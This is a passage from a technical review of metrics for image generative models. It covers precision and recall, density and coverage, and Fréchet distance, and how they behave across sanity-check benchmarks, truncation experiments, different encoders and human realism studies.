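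The 0.97 matches the expected coverage of a perfect model with k = 5, so it is not really an error. The nearest-neighbour estimator's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because this check can reveal false alarms but not missed faults, and an estimator that always returned 1 would also pass. Sykes and colleagues note that their estimator tends to overestimate the ends of the curve.

Simulated data give similar values. Naeem and colleagues compared identical Gaussians in 64 dimensions. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reports scores for two sets of 10,000 samples from one Gaussian in 32 dimensions, as part of a check on the paper's software.

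| Identical distributions | Improved precision | Improved recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians, 32 dimensions (Salvy and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gaussians, 64 dimensions (Naeem and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, DINOv2 features (Sykes and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.74 | not reported | 0.97 |

A published improved precision of 0.73 could therefore belong to a perfect model. The best attainable score varies with the data, so the same score could mean something else with a different encoder. An evaluator can find the best attainable score for a given encoder by comparing one half of the real images with the other. Salvy and colleagues build a similar step into their metric, Clipped Density, which divides the model's score by the score that real samples get against other real samples.

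Researchers disagree about how a metric's score should change when one of two matching sets grows. Vashist and colleagues use real images for both sets and argue that a good diversity metric should improve as the candidate set gets denser. Metrics based on nearest-neighbour balls don't respond properly, because once the balls are large enough, extra samples barely change the score. A benchmark published in 2025 instead fails any metric that keeps changing after the synthetic set reaches 1,000 samples. The benchmark's rule is right for comparing two distributions, where sample size is a nuisance, but a denser set is better for someone who wants to use the generated set itself, for example as training data.

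### Sanity checks for twelve metrics

The benchmark comes from Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), who argue in *Position* that all current metrics of fidelity and diversity are flawed. Earlier papers had each reported a few failures and proposed a metric to fix them, but nobody had tested whether the new metrics also avoided the failures others had found. Räisä and colleagues collected these cases, added some of their own, and tested six pairs of metrics on all of them. Most checks use 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic samples from simple distributions, often in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

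A program checks each metric's average over ten repeats against the pass criteria. Some criteria concern the shape of the results. For example, as one Gaussian moves past another, the metric's values must form a bell-shaped curve whose peak is at least 0.2 above both ends and within 0.1 of the highest value anywhere. Other criteria require particular values, usually within 0.05 of 0 or 1. A metric must pass at every number of dimensions tested, including 64.

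The tests apply 30 criteria to each metric: 14 for general behaviour, 13 for correct values in extreme cases, two for stability as the number of samples changes, and one for indifference to the scale of a variable. The next table shows how many criteria each metric passes, with the fidelity metric first and the diversity metric second in each cell. It includes one pair not yet discussed, Alaa and colleagues' integrated α-precision and β-recall, which use a network trained to pack the real data into a sphere and compare how much of each set lies in spheres of different sizes.

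| | Behaviour (of 14) | Extreme values (of 13) | All criteria (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 8, 5 | 2, 4 | 11, 9 |
| Density and coverage | 8, 5 | 8, 7 | 18, 13 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 6, 5 | 3, 3 | 11, 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 4, 4 | 5, 8 | 10, 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 5, 5 | 4, 3 | 10, 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 9, 7 | 2, 2 | 13, 10 |

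Only 136 of the 360 results are passes. All twelve metrics gave sensible results when one Gaussian moved past another, and all twelve failed to reach the right value for two overlapping cubes. In some high-dimensional checks, the density metric rose to around 200. The pass totals don't rank the metrics fairly, because the moving Gaussian appears in three versions and some checks matter only for tabular data. Räisä and colleagues don't recommend an overall winner, and they conclude that no metric is suitable for judging whether a model is good in absolute terms rather than better than another model.

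The cubes show how hard some of these problems are. Their overlap has a volume of 0.2, so the true curve is a rectangle with its corner at a precision and recall of 0.2. In 64 dimensions, a shift of only 0.025 along each side reduces the overlap that far. The cubes' centres are only 0.2 apart, while two random points in the same cube are typically about 3.3 apart, so a metric based on distances can hardly detect the shift, even though most samples from each cube lie outside the other.

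The benchmark leaves out every metric that produces a curve, including the original one from Sajjadi and colleagues and its successors, so the results don't show how those metrics would perform. Räisä and colleagues say they excluded them because single numbers are easier to interpret and much more common in practice. They also left out topological precision and recall, which took more than 30 minutes on 1,000 two-dimensional samples.

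The criteria also don't specify which part of the curve the metrics should match. For Gaussians with different centres, they require a score near 0 when the centres are far apart. This fits the middle of the curve but not its ends, since the highest precision is 1 at any distance. For Gaussians with the same centre but different widths, they require fidelity near 1 when the synthetic Gaussian is very narrow. This fits the high-precision end, but at λ = 1 the true precision is at most 0.01. This second requirement also conflicts with the view of Sykes and colleagues that a dog photograph with slight noise should get low precision against white noise.

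Salvy and colleagues, who ran their own metrics on the benchmark, call some of its criteria harsh and one incorrect.

### Stretched, irrelevant and nested features

Three of the checks imitate problems that an encoder could cause. In one, two Gaussians in two dimensions lie six standard deviations apart along the first axis and do not differ along the second. Räisä and colleagues multiplied the second axis by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and required the score to stay constant. Of the twelve metrics, only improved precision and improved recall failed.

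For most of the metrics, Räisä and colleagues first rescale every variable to have a standard deviation of 1 in the real data, which undoes the stretching before any distances are measured. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that those metrics can handle stretching in raw encoder outputs, which aren't rescaled.

Another check keeps the gap of six standard deviations on one axis and adds up to 1,000 axes on which the distributions are identical. The true curve doesn't change, because a classifier can ignore the added axes, and its precision at λ = 1 stays at 0.003. All twelve metrics failed this check. With 1,000 extra axes, two samples are typically 44.7 apart if they come from the same set and 45.1 apart if they come from different sets. The difference of 0.4 is smaller than the ordinary variation in these distances, which is about 1.

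Integrated α-precision and β-recall came closest to passing. Räisä and colleagues suggest that the trained network made the one useful difference detectable again. This is some evidence that an estimator that fails on the original variables can work with a suitable encoder.

*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) tests the metrics on nested spheres. The real samples lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the generated samples lie on the surface of a sphere of radius r with the same centre. Unless r is 1, the surfaces never touch, so precision and recall should both be 0. In two dimensions, improved precision and recall behave roughly as they should. In high dimensions, precision is close to 1 and recall is close to 0 if the generated sphere is inside the real one, and the values are reversed if it is outside.

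The cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Two random directions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras:

- two real samples are about √2 apart, which makes the nearest-neighbour balls around real samples almost that large
- a generated sample is about √(1 + r²) from a real one, which is less than √2 if r is below 1 and more than √2 if r is above 1.

Generated samples therefore fall into the real balls on the inner side but not on the outer side. At r = 0.5, every generated sample is halfway to the centre, yet its distance to the real samples is 1.12, well below the radius of the real balls. The balls around generated samples have a radius of about r√2, which exceeds √(1 + r²) only if r is above 1, so recall is high on the outer side.

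Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove that, as the dimension grows, precision tends to 1 for distributions inside the real sphere and to 0 for those outside it, unless the number of samples grows exponentially. In their simulations, more samples reduced this asymmetry in 16 dimensions but made almost no visible difference above 64.

Coverage has the opposite asymmetry from recall because it uses balls around real samples. Precision and its counterpart differ in the same way. The symmetric scores take the smaller value in each pair, which is near 0 on both sides. They were the only pair in the benchmark to pass the sphere check for both fidelity and diversity, but they failed many of the basic checks.

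The sphere check also conflicts with the check that uses Gaussians of different widths. In 64 dimensions, samples from a standard Gaussian lie at a distance of about 8 from the centre, with little variation, and samples from the narrowest synthetic Gaussian lie at about 2.5. The two sets look much like nested spheres, but the benchmark requires high fidelity for the narrow Gaussian and low fidelity for the inner sphere. Three fidelity metrics passed the behaviour criterion for the Gaussians and two others passed it for the spheres, but none passed it for both. At least some of the failures reflect conflicting ideas of what precision should mean.

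### From simulated samples to real features

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed also looked for the asymmetry in images, whose features do not lie on a perfect sphere. They compared 10,000 training images with 10,000 test images, using VGG16 features of celebrity faces and of CIFAR-10. Shrinking the training features towards their mean raised precision, and expanding them raised recall, as with the spheres. Changing the contrast of the images had a similar effect. Images with 40% of their normal contrast had higher precision than images with normal contrast.

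The symmetric scores reduced the gap but didn't remove it, possibly because VGG16 responds differently to higher and lower contrast. A randomly initialised network with 64 outputs gave similar results, so training on ImageNet can't be the cause, and changing the encoder is not a reliable fix. The problem seems to come from measuring nearest-neighbour distances among many features. With either encoder, this could raise the precision of a model that produces dull images.

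Räisä and colleagues defend their checks against the objection that they are too simple to represent real data. They argue that simple distributions isolate one fault at a time and make the right answer clear, and that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. Even if some checks are irrelevant or flawed, they say, every metric fails so many that removing a few would still leave it with many failures. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful, but say its users need to know where it fails.

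The first reply is only partly convincing. The contrast experiment supports it, because a fault found on spheres also appeared in real features. But each check fixes the ratio of useful to useless variation, and nobody knows that ratio for a given encoder and fault. A metric that misses one useful axis among 1,000 may work well if the encoder spreads the same fault over 50 outputs. Simulations also start with the feature vectors, so they can't test whether the encoder kept the property that matters.

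Salvy and colleagues avoid some of these problems by mixing real images and noise in known proportions. They split CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 images, treated one half as generated, and gradually replaced its images with random noise. They used a large DINOv2 encoder with 1,024 outputs. They want a score of 0.7 when 30% of the images are noise. Most fidelity metrics fell in a straight line, as they should, but their own Clipped Coverage was the only diversity metric that did. They had calibrated it to produce that line, so its success is weak evidence that it would work for other faults.

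Salvy and colleagues also found that outliers in real features can distort scores as much as outliers in simulations. Images from RESFLOW, an older model trained on CIFAR-10, got a density of 2.47, although a perfect model would average 1. Of the 50,000 balls around real images, 48,373 contained no generated images, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centred on unusual photographs, including a nearly uniform grey picture of a ship and a picture of a cat on an object of the same colour. When the researchers capped each ball's radius at the median, the density fell to 0.00.

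Mixing photographs and noise in known proportions tests only one kind of fault. The best CIFAR-10 models score about 0.4 on the new metrics, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. The bad samples in their calibration lie outside every real ball, whereas a generated image with a slightly wrong texture may lie just beyond the edge of one. Both count as complete failures, so a score of 0.4 doesn't measure how bad the other images look.

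## Experiments that change one generator and watch the curve

Researchers can also test a metric by deliberately making images less varied or less realistic and checking whether the score changes accordingly. They usually don't know the true curve, but they can often predict which way it should move.

### Adding and dropping classes

In the earliest tests of this kind, Sajjadi and colleagues used real images instead of a generator's output. They compared sets containing one to ten classes with a reference set containing five classes, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10.

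Simon and colleagues showed that the expected curve for a set with q classes is a rectangle if images from different classes never coincide. For q up to 5, the highest precision is 1 and the highest recall is q/5. For q above 5, the highest recall is 1 and the highest precision is 5/q. So four classes give a recall of 0.8, and six give a precision of 0.83. On CIFAR-10, the curves from both the clustering method and the trained classifier followed this pattern. Sajjadi and colleagues also removed topics from a set of sentences, and recall fell as expected.

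Gradually thinning out modes is a harder test than removing whole classes. Naeem and colleagues used ten Gaussian modes in 64 dimensions and gradually moved the generated samples onto one of them, leaving some in the other modes until the end. Improved recall didn't change until that one mode held 90% of the samples, while coverage fell steadily. The same happened with handwritten digits as the share of zeros in the generated set increased.

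Naeem and colleagues count this result against recall, but the highest recall on the curve is 1 as long as every mode keeps some weight, so the metric estimates this maximum correctly. The middle of the curve changes instead. When one mode has 90% of the samples and the other nine share 10%, precision and recall at λ = 1 are both 0.2.

The benchmark from Räisä and colleagues includes both kinds of dropping, and only one of its six diversity metrics passed either check. A third check starts with one of five real modes, adds the other four, and then adds five invented ones, with 1,000 synthetic samples throughout. Clipped Coverage, a metric from Salvy and colleagues, fails this check because it falls when the invented modes are added. They dispute the pass criterion, arguing that the metric should fall because the same 1,000 samples now cover more modes, leaving fewer for each real one. The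 two groups are looking at different points on the same curve. With all ten modes present, the highest recall is still 1, but recall at λ = 1 has dropped to 0.5.

*CADMA* (2026) makes the related criticism that two generators can get similar recall scores even though they lack diversity in different ways. It proposes separate scores for mode dropping and mode collapse.

### Truncation in StyleGAN

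Truncation makes a trained generator's images cleaner but less varied, without any retraining. StyleGAN draws a face in two steps. One network turns random noise into a vector w, and a second network turns w into a picture. Truncation pulls w towards its average, w̄:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w) .$$

At ψ = 1 the vectors don't change. At ψ = 0.5 each vector is half as far from the average as before, and at ψ = 0 they all equal the average.

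Kynkäänniemi and colleagues expected precision to approach 1 and recall to approach 0 as ψ approaches 0. The improved precision and recall metrics moved in those directions with VGG16 features, and the results with Inception features were very similar. But the clustering estimates of both precision and recall rose as truncation weakened, which they count as a failure.

Using density and coverage, Naeem and colleagues found the same pattern as the 2019 paper, and density changed more than improved precision did. They also truncated the random inputs of another type of generator, a variational autoencoder trained on handwritten digits. Coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291, while density barely changed, from 0.208 to 0.205. So this model lost variety without gaining fidelity, contrary to the usual trade-off.

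Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried a truncation method that exposes a fault in their metric. It replaces a random subset of the w vectors with the average and leaves the rest alone. The model can still produce every face it could before, so the highest recall should stay the same, but the measured recall rose slightly. This is because the sample has fewer distinct faces, so neighbours are further apart and the balls around generated faces grow.

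Other experiments changed how StyleGAN was trained. Removing a layer meant to increase variation shifted the balance towards precision, as expected. Disabling progressive growing, a training technique meant to improve both quality and variety, lowered both precision and recall. These results support the metric, but they use only VGG16 features, so they don't show how much the choice of encoder matters.

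### The same faces through four encoders

Sykes and colleagues repeated the truncation experiment with StyleGAN2, the next version of the generator, and estimated whole curves. They passed the generated faces and the FFHQ photographs through Inception-V3, VGG16, VGG16 with random weights, and the small DINOv2 encoder. For each encoder, they used three estimators (improved precision and recall, coverage, and nearest neighbours with data splitting) and summarized the curves.

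The area under the curve, the F-scores and precision at 5% recall behaved the same way across encoders, whichever estimator produced the curve. A VGG16 with random weights gave results very similar to those from the trained VGG16 and DINOv2.

The exception was the highest precision under improved precision and recall, where Inception gave a different result from the other encoders. Sykes and colleagues suspect that the generator caused this. The original StyleGAN adds new noise each time it generates an image, so its faces still differ slightly at ψ = 0, whereas their version of StyleGAN2 is deterministic and returns an identical face every time.

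If all the generated vectors are identical, either all of them lie inside a ball around a real vector or none does, so improved precision must be exactly 1 or 0. A small difference in where an encoder places that one face relative to the nearest photographs could then switch the score between 0 and 1.

### Precision for a single repeated image

Sykes and colleagues want the highest precision to be 0 even when the model repeats one clean, realistic face. As with the dog photograph and white noise, the real distribution gives any exact feature vector a probability of zero, so it has no overlap with the repeated face and the whole curve is the point (0, 0).

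Coverage and the nearest-neighbour estimator both gave 0 in the experiment. Coverage did so because the ball around a generated face reaches to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, which is an identical copy, so the ball has a radius of 0 and contains no photographs. Improved precision uses balls around the photographs instead and can give 1. By the definition, then, the falling precision of the clustering method was closer to the truth at full truncation than the high precision favoured in the 2019 paper.

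However, ψ = 0 is a special case. Suppose a single feature has a Gaussian distribution for both real and truncated faces, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 for real faces and ψ for truncated ones.

| ψ | Highest precision | Precision and recall at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As ψ decreases, the middle of the curve falls gradually, but the highest precision stays at 1 until ψ reaches 0, where it drops to 0. With 50 independent features of this kind and ψ = 0.5, precision reaches 1 only at a recall of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small for any set of samples to reveal. A correct result at ψ = 0 is therefore weak evidence that an estimator works well at the truncation settings people use.

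Someone who only wants to know whether each picture looks like a real face would reasonably prefer a score of 1, but improved precision may give that score for the wrong reason. In the test with nested spheres, points near the centre of a high-dimensional cloud fell inside the balls around real samples even though they were nothing like those samples. If truncation moves faces towards the centre of the feature space, improved precision would rise whether or not the faces looked better.

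### The case for random encoders

Naeem and colleagues proposed random encoders because they doubted that a network trained on ImageNet photographs would be suitable for evaluating other kinds of data. They compared the trained VGG16, which has 4,096 outputs, with a version that had random weights and only 64 outputs. The two showed the same trend on truncated StyleGAN faces but gave different results on handwritten digits and on spectrograms (pictures of sound) of spoken digits.

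| Generated data | Score | Trained VGG16 | Random VGG16, 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Density | 0.047 | 0.491 |
| Spoken digits | Improved recall | 0.029 | 0.572 |
| Spoken digits | Coverage | 0.020 | 0.653 |

The generated digits looked good and the speech included many different digits, so the paper calls the higher scores more sensible. This is some evidence against the trained encoder, since a coverage of 0.020 is hard to believe for a model that generates most of the digits. It is weaker evidence for the random encoder, because an encoder can also raise the curve by discarding information. The two networks in the table differ in both length and training, so these numbers alone can't show which difference mattered.

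Sykes and colleagues suggest sharply reducing the number of outputs of a random encoder to make estimation easier. Because the encoder is untrained, it has no bias from a dataset, but its architecture still biases its features.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*, examined those preferences by finding the photographs nearest to a generated face under several encoders. With the trained Inception network, all the neighbours were adults wearing caps, and caps are an ImageNet class. With random networks, the neighbours had similar colours and brightness but varied widely in age, gender and background.

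They then damaged 50,000 ImageNet photographs in four ways and measured the Fréchet distance from the originals. The table shows the distances at the strongest level of each type of damage. In the last column, images from other datasets replace 75% of the photographs. SwAV is an encoder trained without labels, and ViT is a transformer, unlike VGG. Each encoder has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

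| Encoder | Blur | Noise | Colour changes | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained | 40.67 | 41.09 | 28.16 | 89.63 |
| SwAV, trained | 10.66 | 3.41 | 7.37 | 17.50 |
| VGG, random | 0.84 | 0.07 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| ViT, random | 1.20 | 0.04 | 229.07 | 19.90 |

The foreign images worsen the score most with both trained encoders, while the colour changes worsen it most with both random ones. With the random VGG, a set that is three-quarters foreign images scores better than a blurred set. This is a serious objection to using it alone, at least when it matters what the pictures show. However, Lee and colleagues argue that trained encoders are too sensitive to noise that people hardly notice, and recommend using both types.

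Results from random encoders also vary with the draw of weights. Over five draws, the Fréchet distance for one image generator, BigGAN, had a standard deviation of about a third of its mean with random VGG and two thirds with random Inception, but only 6% with random ViT. Lee and colleagues also compared models in pairs, and the order within each pair was the same in every draw. They recommend using random transformers and averaging over several draws.

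### Prompts and guidance in Stable Diffusion

Sykes and colleagues also ran two experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using only DINOv2 features. A user can change this model's output by editing the text prompt or adjusting the guidance scale.

The first experiment used 40,000 images for the prompt "butterfly" as the reference set and 40,000 for "blue butterfly" as the generated set. All the estimators showed that something was missing, but their results differed on what it was.

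| Estimate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Coverage, highest values | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Nearest neighbours with splitting, F-scores | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Most of the loss is in recall when measured with improved precision and recall, but in precision when measured with coverage. The table gives F-scores for the nearest-neighbour curve instead of its end points, because the end points were high but the curve fell steeply away from them. All three rows come from the same feature vectors, so the encoder can't have caused the disagreement.

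The true highest precision is unknown because the longer prompt changed more than colour. If it had changed only colour, the highest precision would be 1, and both 0.65 and 0.14 would be too low. But Sykes and colleagues picked out the blue butterflies in the reference set by hand and found that most had white backgrounds, while the "blue butterfly" images had more varied ones, such as blue gradients. Some loss of precision may therefore be real. A cleaner test would use only blue butterflies selected from a second batch of "butterfly" images. The true highest precision would then be 1, and the true highest recall would be the share of butterflies that are blue.

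The second experiment used one prompt, for a landscape with mountains and rivers, and varied the guidance scale from 1 to 15. Images made at a scale of 5 served as the reference. Precision and recall peaked at 5 and fell at lower and higher scales. Even at the peak, improved precision and recall stayed well below 1, as they had in the earlier check with two matching sets. Weak guidance produced more varied scenery but poorer images, while strong guidance made the colours more vivid.

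Precision and recall fell together, unlike in the truncation experiment. Stronger guidance narrows the range of images but also changes how they look, and that change in appearance lowers both metrics. The peak only modestly supports the metrics, since any reasonable distance between distributions should be smallest when the two settings match.

### What agreement between encoders can show

Random and trained encoders may match closely on truncated faces because truncation is a very large change. At ψ = 0, the generator returns one image, which every encoder maps to one vector, so the loss of variety is visible in any feature space that spreads the real photographs out, whether or not the encoder was trained. The choice of encoder could still determine the result for smaller changes, especially when comparing two good models with different faults. The truncation experiment cannot test this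 interpretation because it only varies the amount of one kind of change.

Lee and colleagues provide a partial test, though mostly with the Fréchet distance. They compared five pairs of generators using two trained and four random encoders. With either trained encoder, the second model scored better in every pair. The table shows one encoder of each type, and lower scores are better.

| Pair of models | Training data | Inception, trained | ViT, random |
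|---|---|---|---|
| E-VDVAE, ProjectedGAN | Faces | 72.10, 4.18 | 4.87, 0.35 |
| E-VDVAE, ADM-C | ImageNet | 46.23, 8.91 | 2.17, 1.23 |
| StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 | Faces | 4.58, 3.10 | 0.18, 0.13 |
| BigGAN, ADM-U | ImageNet | 6.24, 4.94 | 0.62, 1.61 |
| ProjectedGAN, StyleGAN-XL | Pokémon | 27.88, 25.46 | 2.79, 0.67 |

All four random encoders ordered four of the five pairs as the trained encoders did, but reversed BigGAN and ADM-U. That pair was among the three with smaller gaps under Inception, and both pairs with a wide gap kept their order. This fits the interpretation, but five pairs are very few, and the pair with the narrowest gap also kept its order.

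The kind of fault probably matters as well as the size of the gap. Lee and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that BigGAN's images with odd content rarely have odd colours, so encoders that respond to different properties penalise different images. They found that the rank correlation between the two kinds of oddness was lowest for BigGAN, at 0.127. StyleGAN2 was almost as low, at 0.152, but its pair did not reverse, so the explanation is plausible but not well established.

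For the Pokémon pair, the paper also reports the "improved precision and recall" metrics. StyleGAN-XL had higher recall than ProjectedGAN under every encoder except random Swin, another transformer, which was one of six tested. But recall varied widely between encoders. ProjectedGAN's was 0.012 with SwAV, 0.433 with trained Inception and 0.847 with random Inception. Encoders that rank two models the same way can therefore produce very different estimates of how much of the data each model covers.

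The results on damaged photographs are consistent with this. Every encoder gave a higher distance to stronger blur, noise and colour changes and to more foreign images, but the encoders disagreed about which kind of damage was worst. Truncation is like increasing one kind of damage, so encoders easily agree about its effect. Choosing between two models usually means weighing one kind of fault against another, and encoders can disagree about that.

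## Do model rankings change with the encoder?

The measured effect of truncation is largely the same across encoders, but the ranking of two finished models often depends on the encoder. To decide which ranking to trust, researchers need a standard that doesn't rely on an encoder, most commonly whether people can tell the generated images from real ones.

### People as judges of realism

Stein and colleagues ran what was then the largest human study of generated images. They compared 41 models: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on bedroom photographs. Most were GANs or diffusion models (which start from random noise and remove it step by step). The study covered 17 metrics and 9 encoders.

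Each participant judged 40 practice images and then 200 test images, half of them real and half from a single model. They saw one image at a time, decided whether it was real, and then learned the right answer. At least 25 people judged each model, and the 1,036 participants gave more than 207,000 answers. A model's human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so 50% means people did no better than guessing.

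The diffusion models fooled people most on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the bedrooms, and did about as well as the GANs on faces, but FID often ranked GANs first. The table shows six of the ImageNet models and a set of real validation images. DiT, LDM and ADM are diffusion models. Every column after FID uses a large version of DINOv2, and the Fréchet distance in those columns has the same formula as FID.

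| | Human error | FID | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 15.3% | 2.91 | 214.9 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| GigaGAN | 21.2% | 4.16 | 228.4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ADM | 26.6% | 11.84 | 203.5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| DiT | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| LDM | 30.9% | 4.29 | 112.4 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
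| DiT, strong guidance | 33.0% | 17.24 | 99.2 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| Real validation images | | | 21.0 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

StyleGAN-XL has a clearly better FID than LDM, but its DINOv2 distance is almost twice as large. When people tried to tell real images from generated ones, they made mistakes about twice as often with LDM, a gap of about seven standard errors. The human judgements therefore support the DINOv2 ranking for this pair.

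Other reversals are too small to interpret. StyleGAN-XL and Mask-GIT, a transformer, also swap places between the two encoders, but their DINOv2 distances are nearly equal, at 214.88 and 214.45. The difference between their human error rates is only 1.5 times its standard error.

Among pairs of models trained on the same data, the two Fréchet distances give opposite orders for 24 of 55 pairs on ImageNet, 16 of 28 on the bedrooms and 12 of 35 on faces (leaving out one tie in FID). Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of 78 pairs change order, but the models have FIDs from 1.79 to 48.29, so most of those pairs are easy to order.

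### Precision does not follow human judgement

Stein and colleagues tabulate precision, recall, density and coverage only for DINOv2, and plot the results for the other encoders. The next table gives rank correlations with the human error rate, calculated from the published scores. A value of 1 means that a metric ranks the models in the same order as the human error rate, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that models the metric rates highly tend to look less realistic.

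| Metric | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, Inception (FID) | 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.42 |
| Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Precision, DINOv2 | −0.39 | 0.67 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Density, DINOv2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Recall, DINOv2 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Coverage, DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

These correlations have wide margins of error. With only nine models, as for faces, two unrelated rankings have a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about 5% of the time. The gap between the two Fréchet distances on faces could therefore easily be due to chance, while the gaps on ImageNet and the bedrooms are hard to attribute to chance.

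DINOv2 clearly improves the Fréchet distance on two of the four datasets. It makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where FID already works well, and shows no sign of helping on faces. For one pair of face models, FID is closer to human judgement. InsGen, a GAN, had a human error rate of 25.5% and LDM had 18.6%, a gap of nearly three standard errors. InsGen had the better FID (3.46 against 8.11), but LDM had the better DINOv2 distance (227 against 436).

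The results for precision are worse, because the least realistic model scores highest on both CIFAR-10 and faces. On CIFAR-10, people found RESFLOW's images the easiest to spot as fake, but it has the highest DINOv2 precision of any model, 0.87, compared with 0.88 for real test images. PFGM++, a diffusion model that fooled people 44% of the time, gets 0.75. On faces, the least realistic model, Efficient-vdVAE, gets 0.86, and the most realistic, StyleNAT, gets 0.79.

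The estimator probably causes much of this, through the oversized balls and the bias towards the centre of the feature space described earlier. Stein and colleagues find that precision does not consistently correlate with human error rate, even for encoders whose Fréchet distance does. They conclude that precision measures more than fidelity, and recommend the Fréchet distance over precision.

They also criticize recall and coverage because both correlate with human error under good encoders, which a pure measure of diversity should not do. This argument is weaker, because better models may be better at both realism and variety, in which case accurate metrics of the two would still be correlated. RESFLOW, for example, has a recall of 0.01 and looks unrealistic, and it may in fact lack both variety and realism.

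### Why human error cannot test recall

Human error in telling real images from generated ones is a direct check on realism, so it is a reasonable check on precision, but it can't show whether recall is right. A participant who sees a single image learns nothing about the images the model never makes. A generator that returned the same flawless photograph every time could pass as real on first viewing while missing nearly all of the data.

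In the first table, strong guidance raises DiT's human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0% and lowers its recall from 0.84 to 0.60. But coverage barely changes (0.94 to 0.95), so it does not reflect the loss of variety that is obvious in the printed samples.

Stein and colleagues also measure that loss with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. Computing it requires an encoder but no reference images. The table gives the score for ordinary DiT first, then for DiT with strong guidance.

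| Encoder | Average within a class | All images together |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 5.50, 3.25 | 89.0, 129.9 |
| CLIP | 10.17, 5.72 | 27.6, 31.9 |
| SwAV | 6.42, 4.40 | 43.5, 59.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 23.52, 8.73 | 824.3, 687.6 |
| DINOv2 | 14.17, 5.61 | 688.5, 671.5 |

Within a class, ordinary DiT has the higher diversity score with every encoder. Over all images, the order depends on the encoder, even though the images and the formula are the same. Guidance makes images of the same class more alike but can make the classes easier to tell apart, so the score over all images depends on how strongly an encoder's features reflect class. The DINOv2 gap of 2.5% has no error bar, however, and may be noise.

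Human error still limits the true curve, including recall. People who sort images into real and generated act as a classifier, so at λ = 1, precision and recall are both at most the sum of their two error rates, which is twice the human error rate when half the images are real. On ImageNet, this limit is about 0.31 for StyleGAN-XL and about 0.57 for ordinary DiT (both estimated from samples of people and images). DINOv2 gives these models precisions of 0.82 and 0.93. Those scores estimate the high-precision end of the curve in feature space, so they don't contradict the limits, but the models are much further from the real data than the scores suggest. A high human error rate doesn't prove that recall is high.

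The evidence is against two other explanations of the conflict with FID. The first is that people mistake unusual images for fakes, which would give diverse models unfairly low human error rates. Stein and colleagues found no link between how rare a real image was and how often people judged it fake on ImageNet or faces. A small link on the bedrooms disappeared after they removed the 6% of real images that people most often called fake, many of them apparently computer renderings. The second explanation is that GANs get better FID scores because their images are more diverse. But GigaGAN's Vendi scores are further from the training data's than those of most diffusion models, and its FID is still better than many of theirs.

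### What the heatmaps suggest, and the case for DINOv2

Stein and colleagues added one image to a set of 49,999 and mapped which parts of that image most influenced the Fréchet distance, to see what an encoder responds to. Inception focused on whatever matched an ImageNet class. ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier trained on a larger dataset with more classes, gave similar maps, so Inception's age does not explain this focus.

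Among the encoders trained without class labels, SwAV and SimCLRv2 often missed important parts of the image. CLIP focused on a few main things, such as the eyes and lips in a face or the bed in a bedroom. Stein and colleagues suspect this comes from its training on captions, which rarely mention texture or fine detail. MAE and data2vec, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, responded to textures and shapes across the whole image. DINOv2 usually covered the whole structure of the image while still picking out the important objects, which Stein and colleagues argue is closest to what an evaluator should want.

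The maps are a sensible reason to distrust Inception for faces, but they are fairly weak evidence for choosing between the better encoders, because they show few pictures and someone has to decide what a good map looks like. Different encoders also did best in a numerical test. It used an existing dataset in which people had chosen which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original, and the distances from MAE and data2vec matched those choices best. Stein and colleagues discount this result because some of the distortions don't change what a picture shows and so shouldn't change its vector much.

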